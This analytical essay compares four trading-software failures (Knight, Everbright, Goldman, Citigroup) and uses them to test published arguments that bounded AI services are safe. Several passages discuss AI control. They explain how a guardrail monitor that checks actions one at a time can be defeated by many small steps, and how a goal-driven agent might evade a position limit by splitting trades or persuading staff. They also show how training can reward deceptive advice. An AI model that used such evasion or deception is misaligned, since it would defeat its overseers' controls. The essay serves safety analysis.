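Everbright put its loss at 194 million yuan ($32 million). Finextra gives $85.5 million, but that is close to the penalty of 523.3 million yuan, so someone may have confused the two. Most of the penalty had little to do with the software. Chinese investors could not sell shares on the day they bought them, so Everbright sold exchange-traded funds and bet on a fall in the index before disclosing its mistake. The regulator treated those trades as insider trading. Shine's *Everbright slapped with record fine* (2013) puts the profit on them at 87.21 million yuan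 and the fine at five times that. Together these make 523.3 million yuan, so the penalty seems to include the confiscated profit.

### Goldman's one-dollar options

On 20 August, Goldman Sachs mistakenly sent about 16,000 options orders to the exchanges in less than an hour, before normal trading began. The SEC (2015) traced them to new software for matching the firm's internal options orders with its customers' orders. A wrong setting turned "contingent orders" into live ones and priced them all at $1. About 1.5 million contracts changed hands within minutes of the opening.

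Goldman had automatic controls that could have caught much of this. It checked the prices of its options orders, but before the opening it allowed a far wider range than during the day. The SEC found that the daytime range would have intercepted thousands of the orders. Knight's price cap had a similar gap because it did not cover orders for the opening auction. Goldman also had circuit breakers that shut off outgoing orders when the rate passed a set level. Several tripped that morning, but an employee lifted them. The SEC found that staff responsible for the circuit breakers did not fully understand the firm's policy on them.

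The loss was about $38 million against a potential $500 million, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney. Much of the difference presumably came from the exchanges, which cancelled or repriced many of the trades under their rules on obvious errors. Knight got far less help. According to the Shanghai exchange's comparison of the two cases, the American exchanges cancelled Knight's trades only where the price was at least 30 percent away from the opening price, which fits the small number of stocks whose trades were cancelled. A mistake is easier to identify when an option worth $10 sells for $1 than when a share trades 4 percent too high, since the share could be reacting to news.

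Goldman paid a penalty of $7 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also found, unrelated to the accident, that Goldman calculated only once every 30 minutes how much of its capital limit it had used, and that it lacked the automatic stop the market access rule required. At Knight's average pace, a firm could build up about $4.4 billion of positions between two calculations.

### What Citigroup's hard limits let through

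On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a customer's trade. The order screen had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. One unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

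Two British regulators published their findings two years later, each in a *Final Notice* (2024). The Financial Conduct Authority supervises conduct in the markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority is responsible for the soundness of banks.

The trader did check the order. A field on the screen should have shown the number of units times the unit price, but the price source was unavailable, so the software used −1 instead. The screen displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields showed the true total, but the trader did not look at them.

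The software then listed 711 warnings in a window that showed 18 at a time. Of the 711, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader dismissed together without scrolling down. One soft block, for baskets worth more than $100 million, would normally have shown the basket's value, but because of the missing price it showed only a message that the value could not be found. A final window showed a total of about $196 billion for the remaining orders, and the trader clicked "OK".

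| What happened to the order | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on the order screen stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected part of it | 7 | $7 billion |
| The selling algorithm received the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended part of that during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Part was still live when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
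| Citigroup actually sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks stopped more than half of the order by value but let $196 billion through because they checked each stock separately. They rejected an order for any single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares, so a basket of 349 stocks could in principle have reached almost $700 billion without exceeding the value limit. Checking Knight's child orders one at a time would have had the same weakness.

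Citigroup had no hard block on the basket's total value in London, although its New York desk had used one since May 2013. The FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled the entire basket. For some other orders, the firm used a block that rejected any order for more than 95 percent of a stock's average daily trading, and this would also have cancelled the entire basket. Knight, too, had a protection in one part of the firm that was missing from another.

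The selling algorithm worked as Citigroup intended. It spread each sale over the rest of the day, so in 14 minutes the firm sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion. The slow pace gave staff time to notice the problem, but those responsible for monitoring did not. The desk watching the algorithm was covering for absent colleagues. It received 284 alerts about very large orders and passed none of them on. When European prices fell, its staff phoned other desks and read the newswires to find out why. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team did not send an e-mail until 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the sale.

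The Citigroup trader noticed the mistake at 9:07, after seeing that the firm was $800 million short when it should have been more than $1 billion long, and cancelled the order at 9:10 after several attempts. By then an index of European shares outside Britain had briefly fallen to just over 4 percent below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million. The Financial Conduct Authority fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling.

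Within two weeks, Citigroup put a $4 billion hard block on baskets in London and cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million. It also tightened a control that suspended trading in a stock once its price moved by a set percentage. The firm had raised that percentage from 5 to 15 during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

The new ceiling would stop another $444 billion order but would let through a mistaken basket of $3.9 billion, 67 times what the trader meant to sell. At the rate Citigroup lost money on the $1.4 billion, such a mistake would cost about $134 million. A desk that sometimes has good reason to trade billions cannot set its hard limit close to the size of an ordinary order. Citigroup had a much tighter limit of $100 million, but a trader could click past it.

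### How the four failures compare

| | Knight, 2012 | Everbright, 2013 | Goldman, 2013 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What started it | Old code on one server | Code that repeated its orders | Wrong configuration | Human entry in the wrong field |
| Sent | Millions of child orders | $3.8 billion | About 16,000 options orders | $189 billion to the algorithm, out of $444 billion entered |
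| Traded | 397 million shares | $1.2 billion | About 1.5 million contracts | $1.4 billion |
| How long it lasted | 45 minutes | About 2 minutes | Under an hour | 14 minutes |
| What limited or ended it | Staff, or the exchange by some accounts | Exchange rules limited it, staff ended it | Exchanges cancelled or repriced many trades afterwards | Automatic blocks stopped part, the trader cancelled the rest |
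| Loss | $461 million | $32 million | $38 million | $48 million |
| Penalty | $12 million | $85 million, mainly for insider trading | $7 million | £61.6 million |

Old code at Knight, a wrong setting at Goldman and a typing mistake at Citigroup all led software to send orders that nobody wanted, and in each case a limit on the total would have contained the damage. Some automatic limits did trip at Goldman and Citigroup, but a person overrode the ones that could be overridden. Knight's router had no comparable limits.

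The size of the firm also affects how bad a failure looks. A $500 million loss at Goldman would have been larger than Knight's, but Goldman, unlike Knight, could have covered it from its own resources.

### The rules since 2012

Several of the safeguards associated with Knight would have done little to help it. Price bands for single stocks came into use in 2013 in response to the Flash Crash of May 2010, a sudden collapse and recovery of American share prices. Exchanges and other trading venues must prevent trades above an upper price or below a lower one (Goldman Sachs, 2017). The bands initially extended 5 percent either side of a reference price for the most heavily traded shares, and further for others. The SEC made the system permanent in 2019. Because the reference price follows recent trading, the bands would probably never have stopped a trade in most of the stocks Knight was trading,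 whose prices moved only gradually.

Exchange kill switches, which cancel a broker's open orders on an exchange and refuse new ones, are closer to what Knight lacked. American exchanges introduced them in the years after the accident, mostly as an optional service with thresholds that the brokers set. Each exchange acts only on the orders it receives, and SMARS spread its orders over many venues, so a threshold on any one exchange would have taken effect late and stopped only part of the trading.

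Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in November 2014, requires exchanges, clearing houses and the largest alternative trading venues to test their systems, prepare for breakdowns and report them. It does not cover the routers of ordinary brokers. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest broker-dealers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025, leaving routers like SMARS under the older market access rule.

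European law regulates more of what happens inside the trading firm. Since January 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to test their algorithms before using them, to limit the price, size and value of orders, and to have a kill function that can cancel all their open orders on every venue at once. The rules also require a throttle on repeated trades, which the FIA group had only recommended in 2010 and which might have stopped Knight's loops within seconds.

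Britain kept these requirements after leaving the EU, so similar rules applied to Citigroup's London desk in 2022. The Prudential Regulation Authority's fine against Citigroup was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised on the case. The regulator found, among other faults, that Citigroup had tested its systems one by one and had never followed an order through all of them. Knight's test was similarly incomplete because it ran on a single updated server.

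A kill function also depends on someone realising that their own firm is the cause. Citigroup's monitoring staff were looking for an explanation in the news while their own firm was selling, and Knight's staff spent much of the 45 minutes working out which of their systems was at fault. Ten days before the Citigroup fines, Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in the speech *Monsters in the deep?* that trading algorithms need internal stop limits as well as human oversight with a kill switch. He was discussing future systems built on neural networks, which he thought nobody could make fully predictable. The four cases support applying his argument to simpler software too, since people were slow to act in three of them and removed a working limit in the fourth.

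### How often it happens

The Shanghai exchange stated in 2013 that trading errors, "huge or small, happen every day", and that only the large ones attract attention. Its table of earlier cases includes a Japanese trader who in December 2005 sold 610,000 shares at 1 yen each instead of one share at 610,000 yen. South China Morning Post's *Everbright 'fat finger' error sparks mad rally in Shanghai* also links falls in Brent oil in September 2012 and natural gas in January 2013 to electronic trading errors.

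These cases do not show how often such failures happen. The Shanghai exchange's monitoring produced more than 100 alerts a day and passed nearly 1,000 a year on for investigation, but those alerts covered every kind of abnormal trading, including deliberate manipulation. A useful count would have to include the errors that firms' own controls blocked, which firms have little reason to publish. In May 2018, Citigroup bought 2 million shares with no price limit and lost $2.7 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority described that accident publicly six years later, as background to a much larger one.

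This distorts the sample in two ways. Regulators' notices cover failures that got past a firm's controls, so they leave out cases where the controls worked and make limits look less effective than they are. They also leave out many small failures, so faults in trading software must be more common than the published cases suggest. The evidence that limits help therefore comes from details within the cases, and it is fairly good. Citigroup's controls stopped or suspended more than $400 billion of unwanted sales, and cancelled trades probably saved Goldman hundreds of millions of dollars. Three later accidents are too few to show whether the rules since 2012 have made failures rarer.

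The four firms also failed one at a time, but firms that use the same software could fail together. Finextra reported that the company that supplied Everbright's order software had sold trading software to 17 other brokerages and four futures firms. The Chinese regulator widened its investigation to the trading systems of every brokerage in the country.

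## The argument that bounded services are safe, premise by premise

Software faults like Knight's are a regular part of electronic trading, so an argument that bounded services are safe has to address them. The main proponents of such services are more cautious than the phrase "safe by construction" suggests, and whether the Knight loss refutes their position depends on their exact claims.

### What the proponents claim

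Drexler's case rests partly on motives. A service with a short, limited task gains nothing from extra resources or protection against shutdown, as his translation example showed. His case also rests on control. Engineers decide what information a service receives, how much memory and computing time it gets, and whether it keeps anything from one task to the next. They can do this from outside, without having to read what goes on inside a modern AI system, most of which nobody can. They can also watch which other services it calls on. In one of his examples, a system that organises food production has ordinary reasons to use cooking and delivery services, but a request to a service for making neurotoxins could alone trigger a warning.

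He presents these controls as a list of possible measures, leaves open which ones developers will need, and does not claim that they are sufficient. He writes that having the means of control "precludes neither accidents nor abuse". He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and accepts that following his model would not guarantee good behaviour even if everyone involved meant well.

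His chapter on the "ample risks" of AI services warns that people could use services to build dangerous agents, and that malicious people could use them to do more damage. Some services would threaten jobs or privacy, and others would harm the people who enjoy them, as addictive games already do. Connected services might also begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. The chapter does not discuss plain malfunction, in which one service does its own job wrongly and very fast. Elsewhere Drexler predicts that bad interactions between services will probably be routine, and that developers will study the failures and learn from them. So he would presumably have treated an accident like Knight's as an ordinary engineering problem.

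Drexler revisited his argument in 2023, after the arrival of large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that can converse, translate and write code. He thought his general picture had held up, because people were using one general technology to provide many separate services. But he found it far from reassuring that a language model without goals can be prompted to play an agent that has them, even one planning world conquest. He now thought general agents were easier to build than he had supposed, and likely to appear. He expected the main threat to come from irresponsible, malicious or power-hungry people. He also expected services with limited goals to fail less severely than a single powerful agent would.

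In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for one type of system, a "Scientist AI" that they call "trustworthy and safe by design". It would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, without acting to bring anything about. It could serve as a guardrail by estimating how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. Bengio and colleagues argue that understanding the world is intrinsically safer than acting in it. But they warn that somebody could turn their system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach some goal and telling it the results. Preventing that would take further measures, including security and law.

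Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument for the part of the system that makes the predictions, called the Predictor. Its training uses a fixed collection of data, and nothing in the training rewards it for what happens in the world after it answers. Training therefore has no direct reason to produce a Predictor that tries to steer events. It might still produce one by accident, and their central result limits the chance of that:

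probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the fraction of possible Predictors that are dangerous before training starts. More exactly, it is the largest such fraction in any group when the possible Predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training could accidentally multiply that fraction. For illustration, if one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made such Predictors a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both R and C should be small.

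The result covers only harms that would require many coordinated wrong answers or very large errors. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, agents that people build around the Predictor, or deployments in which several Predictors interact. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore places Scientist AI inside a larger system with independent verification and operational controls.

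None of these writers claims that a deployed service is safe through its design alone. A reader could still arrive at that claim by combining their arguments and dropping the caveats. The argument would then have five premises:

1. A bounded service has no motive to seek power, deceive people or resist being stopped.
2. Catastrophic harm comes mainly from systems that have such motives.
3. The limits that designers set for a service hold when people use it.
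4. Engineers can test the parts of a service separately and reuse them safely.
5. People keep the high-stakes decisions.

The premises about motives remove what the argument takes to be the main source of catastrophe, and the other three are supposed to keep ordinary faults small. Knight is enough to refute a guarantee, even though it is only one case.

### Motives to seek power, deceive or resist

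Drexler's best argument for the first premise is that making a system better at one task usually makes it worse at others. A race car, for example, cannot carry a busload of passengers. If developers train a system on a limited task and penalise it for using computing power and causing side effects, planning to acquire resources is a waste, and training tends to remove it. Drexler therefore thinks stronger optimisation makes a system less dangerous when its task is bounded. Many writers on AI had assumed that it makes systems more dangerous, which Drexler thinks is true for open-ended goals with few limits on resources.

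Drexler makes a separate argument about deception by AI systems that give advice. Suppose a plan is worth 100 to a client who follows it, and an honest description persuades the client half the time. If developers score the adviser on the results it produces, an honest description scores 0.5 × 100 = 50 on average. An exaggerated description that persuades the client nine times out of ten scores 90, so training would reward exaggeration. Developers could instead score the adviser on how well the plan works if the client follows it. The score is then 100 however persuasive the description is, so exaggerating gains nothing. He adds that competition between companies may still favour advice that people like to hear.

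Knight's router fits the premise. It did not hide from the staff or interfere with their attempts to stop it. It ran whatever software they installed, including the old version that spread the fault from one server to eight. But a system that does not resist can still be hard to stop, as Knight's staff found while working out which system was at fault.

Knight also gave other people false information when it marked accidental short sales as long, although no system had a reason to deceive them. Someone who relies on a service for information needs it to be accurate as well as free of ulterior motives.

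The router's good behaviour in this respect is weak evidence for the premise, because Power Peg was far too simple to have a motive of any kind. The Knight case therefore can't be used to judge whether a highly capable service would also be free of unwanted motives. That depends on whether training removes unwanted goals, as Drexler argues, and on how often people will prompt or adapt a general model to act as an agent, which worried him in 2023.

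### Whether serious harm needs a motive

There is good reason to think that the worst harms require something to aim at them. Bengio and colleagues compare such a harm to a needle in a haystack, which a system will reliably find only if something guides its search. Suppose a plan to seize power needs 20 different steps, and a random error has a one in ten chance of producing each step. All 20 would come out right by accident about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so chance is a very poor explanation if a system carries out such a plan.

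Knight's router repeated one step, and every repetition added to an unwanted position or lost money on the spread. The loss did not depend on the order of the steps, and no step had to be adapted to the one before. The errors accumulated rather than cancelling out because the same loop produced them all.

The premise is plausible for harms that require many different coordinated actions, but false for harms that a machine can cause by repeating a single action often enough. The damage in the second case depends on how fast the system acts, how much harm each action does and how long it continues.

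Knight's accident does not contradict the result of Bengio and colleagues, since they exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes, but it does show that such mistakes can cause very large losses. It also suggests caution about the word "uncoordinated", because errors from a single source can match without any coordination. If thousands of people consult copies of one Predictor, a gap in its data will mislead them all in the same way, much as one fault in a loop misdirected 4 million trades.

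Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. Their example of a being without affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but cannot act on the world. Knight's router had almost no intelligence and no goals in any demanding sense. Its affordances made it dangerous, because it had a direct connection to the stock market and the firm's money to trade with.

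They also suggest making an AI system less dangerous by narrowing its knowledge, reducing its scope of action and shortening its planning horizon. Power Peg was already narrow in all three respects, but nothing capped the number of orders it sent, so a limit on scope has to cover how many actions a system can take as well as which kinds.

The premise is therefore wrong at the scale of a firm, and Knight provides no evidence either way at the scale of a society. A proponent may fairly reserve the word "catastrophic" for harm that a society cannot undo, and in that sense Drexler may well be right to expect softer failures, since the market recovered within days. But the argument then concludes only that bounded services are unlikely to cause irreversible harm to humanity. A company could not infer from this that such a service would leave it solvent.

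### Whether the designers' limits hold in use

Some of the limits Drexler describes are hard to break. A system cannot use information it never received, however clever it is, and nobody could work out the contents of a Wikipedia article from physics alone. He concludes that engineers can limit what a system can do by limiting the information it has.

At Knight this principle worked against safety, because Power Peg did not receive the share count it needed to stop at the right moment. Detecting that a job is finished is an ability, and it depends on outside information. Engineers who restrict a service's inputs to make it safer have to make sure it still receives the information it needs to stop.

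Drexler also relies on services working in episodes. A translation episode ends when the text does, and a translator that failed to stop would do little harm, since somebody could delete the extra output. An episode of Power Peg ended when enough shares had been traded. The program had to measure that condition in the outside world, and the measurement could fail. Until it stopped, the router was also spending real money. A service that acts until some condition is met therefore needs a working check to keep it bounded, whereas one that takes an input and returns an output is bounded largely by its form.

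The Knight case also weakens his argument that efficiency removes unneeded abilities, which assumes that keeping them uses resources. Power Peg took up a little disk space and no computing time, since nothing called it, whereas removing it meant careful work on code that Knight still needed. Commercial pressure therefore favoured leaving it in place. The argument is stronger for an AI system that developers retrain to be as small and fast as possible than for ordinary software that a firm patches for years.

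A guardrail like the one Bengio and colleagues propose would add a limit outside the service. Before the system takes an action, the Predictor estimates the chance of a specified harm with and without the action. The guardrail blocks the action if it would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set threshold. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not.

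Suppose such a guardrail had checked each of Knight's child orders for the risk of ruining the firm. If that risk stood at 1 percent and one more order for 100 shares would raise it to 1.01 percent, the log-odds would rise by about 0.01. A guardrail that blocked orders over changes that small would block ordinary business. But the changes add up, and about 460 orders in a row, each raising the log-odds by 0.01, would take the risk from 1 percent to 50 percent. At SMARS's average rate, that would have taken a third of a second, and no single order would have stood out.

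The figures are invented, and the true effect of a single order was far smaller, but Knight's and Citigroup's checks on individual orders had the same weakness. A guardrail can avoid it by considering the whole series of orders, and Bengio and colleagues frame their safety argument around sets of decisions that together make a harm possible. Somebody still has to build the surrounding software so that it queries the Predictor about the whole series and keeps a correct count of what has already happened. If that count came from the same broken source as Power Peg's, an honest Predictor would give a sound answer based on a false count.

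### Whether tested parts make a safe whole

Drexler argues that a major advantage of services is that engineers can test each part on its own and reuse it in a new system. A vision component that works well in one machine can go into another. In a single general agent, he says, the equivalent ability would be mixed up with the agent's goals, and the agent might have an incentive to mislead its testers. Knight's software had no such incentive, so testing it should have been comparatively easy.

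At Knight, however, the trouble started with reuse. The count that the firm moved in 2005 presumably worked in its new place, and the reused flag worked on seven of the eight servers. The disaster came from the combination of the flag and the software on the eighth.

| Software on the server | Flag set to "no" | Flag set to "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | Normal trading | Power Peg, with no working count |
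| New code | Normal trading | The new retail programme |

Knight's live test before the launch covered the new code with the flag set to "yes". With two versions of the code and two settings of the flag, there were only four combinations to try, and testing the dangerous one, the old code with the flag set to "yes", would have taken minutes.

Engineers cannot test every combination of versions in a larger system. Ten components that each exist in two versions can be combined in 1,024 ways, and thirty components in more than a billion. Engineers therefore have to rely on rules that keep most combinations from occurring, such as a check that every server runs the same version before trading begins. Drexler is aware that much of the difficulty lies outside the most sophisticated parts of a system. He quotes a Google paper on machine learning which found that the learning code is only a small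 fraction of a real system and that the infrastructure around it is "vast and complex". The missed server and the reused flag were both part of Knight's equivalent of that infrastructure.

A test of Power Peg alone would also have exposed the fault in 2005, which supports Drexler's view that separate testing is valuable. But engineers may not run such tests even when they can.

Drexler asks for tests of whole systems as well as components, so he is not committed to the simplified premise. The premise still fails as a guarantee, because most of Knight's parts worked as intended on 1 August and the firm lost more than $400 million.

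### Whether people keep the important decisions

The last premise is a response to the common worry that competition will force people to hand more and more power to machines. Drexler separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. Tactical decisions are quick and frequent, and he accepts that machines will take over many of them because people are too slow. His two leading examples are missile guidance and financial trading. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and are less urgent, so people can ask AI systems for good options and choose for themselves. He expects senior people to keep this authority, because giving it up would bring them growing risks and shrinking benefits.

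Knight had automated the routing of each small piece of an order, which is the kind of quick, repetitive decision that Drexler expects firms to hand over to machines. Whether to take on $6.65 billion of positions was plainly a strategic decision, and Knight's management never gave it to a machine. No person or program ever made that decision. The positions built up from 4 million tactical trades of about 100 shares each.

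Dividing decisions by type therefore does not protect a firm if small decisions can add up to a large one faster than people can review them. The division has to account for the running total, and something faster than a person has to enforce it.

Drexler's own account suggests a solution. He points out that a strategy can include very fast responses that people approved long beforehand. For example, officials revised American nuclear plans over decades, yet the plans allow for an immediate counterstrike. A capital threshold works the same way on a much smaller scale. A trading firm's managers can take weeks to decide how much to risk, and the computer then applies their decision to every order. If Knight had done this, people would have kept control of the strategic decision without having to react within seconds.

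He is less convincing about decisions under time pressure. He suggests that a leader in a hurry could choose quickly from a menu of excellent options. On 1 August the staff did choose quickly, but they had to come up with the options themselves from poor information, and one of those options was the rollback. People choosing quickly are limited by the options they have, and in an unexpected failure the system meant to supply those options may be the one that has failed.

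### The defence that Knight's router was badly built

A defender of bounded services can accept most of this and still deny that it counts against such services. Drexler described services built from stable parts and surrounded by tests, monitoring and independent checks, and Knight's operation of SMARS fell short on nearly every point.

| What Drexler describes | What Knight had in 2012 |
|---|---|
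| Little ability beyond the task | An unused trading function, still callable after nine years |
| Stable, well-tested components | A function that Knight had altered in 2005 and not retested |
| Tests of the whole system | A live test on one updated server |
| Development kept apart from the working product | Staff replacing software on live servers while they traded |
| Independent checks | Another system that recorded orders as complete but did not inform SMARS |
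| Redundant components | Eight servers that all failed in the same way after the rollback |
| Monitoring in use | E-mails that nobody read in time and a risk display that could not block orders |

This defence succeeds against anyone who presents Knight as a refutation of Drexler, because Knight lacked the safeguards he recommends. The case also supports some of his recommendations. The row on redundancy, for example, shows why he wants independent checks to come from systems that differ from one another. Running eight copies of one program protected Knight against a broken machine but not against a mistake in the program.

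But the defence changes the safety claim. Every row of the table describes something that people have to do to the software or around it, and none of it follows from the software having a narrow task and no goals. SMARS fit that description and still missed almost every row. If a service is safe only when engineers have built, tested and monitored it properly, its safety comes from the engineering, and "safe by construction" describes a standard of work that a particular service may or may not meet.

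The defence could also become empty if people call a service badly built whenever it causes a disaster, because then no disaster can count against well-built services. The defender therefore needs a standard that an inspector could apply before anything goes wrong. Knight was subject to such a standard, because the market access rule already required automatic limits on a firm's exposure. A competent inspector could have found those limits missing from SMARS in early 2012. For AI services, Drexler offers useful directions but few thresholds that an inspector could apply, such as how many combinations of parts to test or how different two checking systems must be. He proposed interim safety guidelines based on what good developers already do, and regarded them as a starting point.

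Safety comes from the engineering, but the engineering is easier when the system is a bounded service. Knight's engineers would have needed only a correct position limit, since the router would not have looked for a way around it. A capable agent with the goal of continuing to trade might split its trades between accounts or persuade an employee to raise the limit. Testing is also easier, since a service without goals has no reason to behave better when it is being watched.

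When something breaks, a system that pursues goals has the advantage of comparing its results with its goal, so it may notice an error that nobody anticipated. An agent that cared about filling customers' orders correctly would have had reason to question buying a millionth share for a customer who wanted 500. Bounded services are therefore not automatically less prone to accidents than equally capable agents. Outside checks on quantities or exposure can make up for this disadvantage. Adding them is a small burden compared with the risks of building a capable agent to do the same job, which favours the service, but only if somebody installs them.

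The argument supports only a weaker claim, that a bounded service is easier to make safe than an equally capable agent if something outside the service limits how much it can do and those limits stay in place when people change the software. This claim does not depend on predicting how the service will fail, because the limits cap its total effect whatever causes the fault.

The claim also applies only while the system remains a service. Bengio and colleagues warn that if somebody places a harmless question-answering system inside a program that carries out its answers and reports back the results, the combination can pursue goals even though the question-answering part has not changed. Limits that were adequate for a system with no reason to evade them may then fail.

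## Whether the fault lay in the software or in the organisation around it

Someone has to make sure a service's limits stay in place when its software changes, and nobody at Knight did. The faulty loop ran for 45 minutes. At the firm's average rate of loss, it would have cost about $10 million if someone had stopped it after a minute. The missing count of filled shares explains why the router kept trading, but only the way the firm was run can explain why it took so long to stop.

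People who study accidents disagree about how much an organisation can do to prevent them. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will produce disasters however well people run them. Other researchers have studied organisations that do dangerous work for years with hardly any accidents. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control in both machines and organisations.

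### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow developed his theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He called such disasters normal accidents because he thought they followed from the nature of the technology, often without any human error. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) explains that he held two properties to make a system prone to them.

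Interactive complexity means that the parts of a system affect each other in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that the output of one step goes straight into the next, leaving people little time to intervene. A warehouse between two factories loosens the coupling, because the second factory can keep working for days after the first breaks down.

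Perrow also distrusted safety devices, because alarms and backups add parts that can interact in new ways and can make people overconfident. He wanted society to give up technologies whose risks outweighed their benefits, and he thought the case for closing every American nuclear plant was clear.

Knight's router was about as tightly coupled as a system can be, since each pass through the loop immediately sent the next order. In *Preventing Crashes*, Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman call disruptions like Knight's "the natural consequence" of a decade of changes in share trading, a view close to Perrow's.

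Interactive complexity fits the case less well. Nobody planned the chain of events that led from the 2005 code change to the missed server, and Knight's staff could not see it on the morning of the accident. But the chain was short, and a few minutes of testing would have exposed it. Perrow's central claim is that accidents will happen whatever the organisation does, and Knight is a poor test of this because it lacked even the automatic limits that the law required. Perrow refused to call the 2008 financial crisis a normal accident because he blamed it on wrongdoing by financiers. Nobody has accused Knight's staff of anything similar, but their accident also resulted from decisions that the firm could have made differently.

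Later trading failures give some support to Perrow's doubts about safety devices. Goldman's staff lifted circuit breakers under a policy they did not fully understand, and Citigroup's trader clicked past hundreds of warnings. Yet Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the same mistaken order. Perrow's worry therefore seems strongest for devices that people have to interpret or can override. A fixed ceiling on a firm's position adds little complexity, and it loosens the coupling because the router must stop at the ceiling until a person has looked.

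### Firms that try to be highly reliable

Researchers who have studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and firefighters conclude that good organisation can keep dangerous technology under control. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe identify five habits that these "high-reliability organisations" share. Their members look for small failures and report them, resist simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from trouble, and defer to whoever knows most about a problem, regardless of rank.

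Min and Borch point out that most of these organisations are public bodies that rarely face competitors, so they can put reliability ahead of profit more easily than a trading firm. To find out whether trading firms could work similarly, they and their colleagues held 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020, mostly at firms that trade by algorithm. They looked most closely at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that uses machine learning to trade futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now). They interviewed 18 of its staff, visited three times and read 324 pages of internal documents.

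In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the undersea cables that linked Tyler to its American markets. Tyler's trading system ran on a computer next to the exchange's own system in Illinois, so it could keep trading, but the staff in London had lost the fast connection they used to watch it. An automatic alert set off an incident procedure the firm had prepared in advance. The head of trading tried a slower monitoring tool supplied by the exchange, decided it was not good enough, and activated the kill switch. Tyler stopped trading although its system was working normally. The connection came back about twelve hours later, and the staff checked all their orders and reviewed how they had handled the incident.

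| Habit | Tyler Capital, February 2017 | Knight, 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for small failures | Treated a loss of monitoring as an emergency | Did not generally read the e-mails that mentioned Power Peg |
| Resisting simple explanations | Looked into what the lost connection could mean for the business | Removed the new code from servers where it was working |
| Attention to daily operations | Monitored the network as well as the trading system | Relied on a risk display that ran late and did not show the limits |
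| Preparing to recover | Followed a procedure written beforehand | Had no procedure for incidents |
| Deferring to expertise | Head of trading led the response | Technology staff led the search, with no guidance on when to disconnect |

Tyler still took almost 30 minutes to press the switch. At Knight's average pace, a router would build up about $4.4 billion of positions in that time. Min and Borch accept that most firms would respond much faster to a critical fault, but they conclude that careful people also need automatic controls as a backup. Good habits would have shortened Knight's accident, but keeping it small would have required a control that acted within seconds.

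Tyler may also be an unusually good example. Min and Borch think it has probably gone further than most trading firms, and its managers had an interest in looking responsible. The researchers tried to allow for this by checking what people told them against documents and their own observations. They found that the standard measures across the industry are more modest, with firms testing strategies on past data, increasing the size of new strategies gradually and having a kill switch.

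In 2018 Tyler also hired an American law firm to simulate a disaster and then a lawsuit. Staff had to loosen some of the trading system's controls before the disaster could happen even in a simulation. Afterwards they strengthened some of their monitoring procedures, although the lawyers had judged the existing protections extremely strong. Knight's compliance staff, by contrast, had never considered what a malfunction in SMARS would do.

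### How much a missing procedure explains

Knight had no written procedure for developing or installing code on SMARS, although other groups in the firm did. The SEC counts this among Knight's violations. John Allspaw, who wrote the Kitchen Soap post, thinks that missing documents explain little. Aircraft carrier crews write down little of their work and learn it by doing it at sea. Following rules can also be dangerous. In the 1949 Mann Gulch wildfire in Montana, the firefighters who died were the ones who kept carrying their tools, as their organisation required.

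This is a good argument against treating paperwork as a cause of the accident. However, carrier crews make up for missing paperwork with constant practice. Any unwritten routine Knight's technicians had did not include checking that all eight servers matched, since nobody noticed the one that differed for several days.

Allspaw also objects that having a second person check the code would not guarantee safety, but a check can still be worthwhile. If a technician misses a server once in 100 installations and a colleague catches nine out of ten misses, the mistake gets through only once in 1,000 installations.

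Allspaw is more persuasive about the search for the fault. The SEC criticised Knight for having no procedure to guide its staff in a serious incident, and he replies that diagnosis depends on practice and improvisation, which nobody can write down beforehand. But people can disconnect a system without having diagnosed it, and the SEC specifically wanted guidance on when to do that. Knight's staff looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. If they had had a rule to disconnect it first, they could have taken their time finding the cause.

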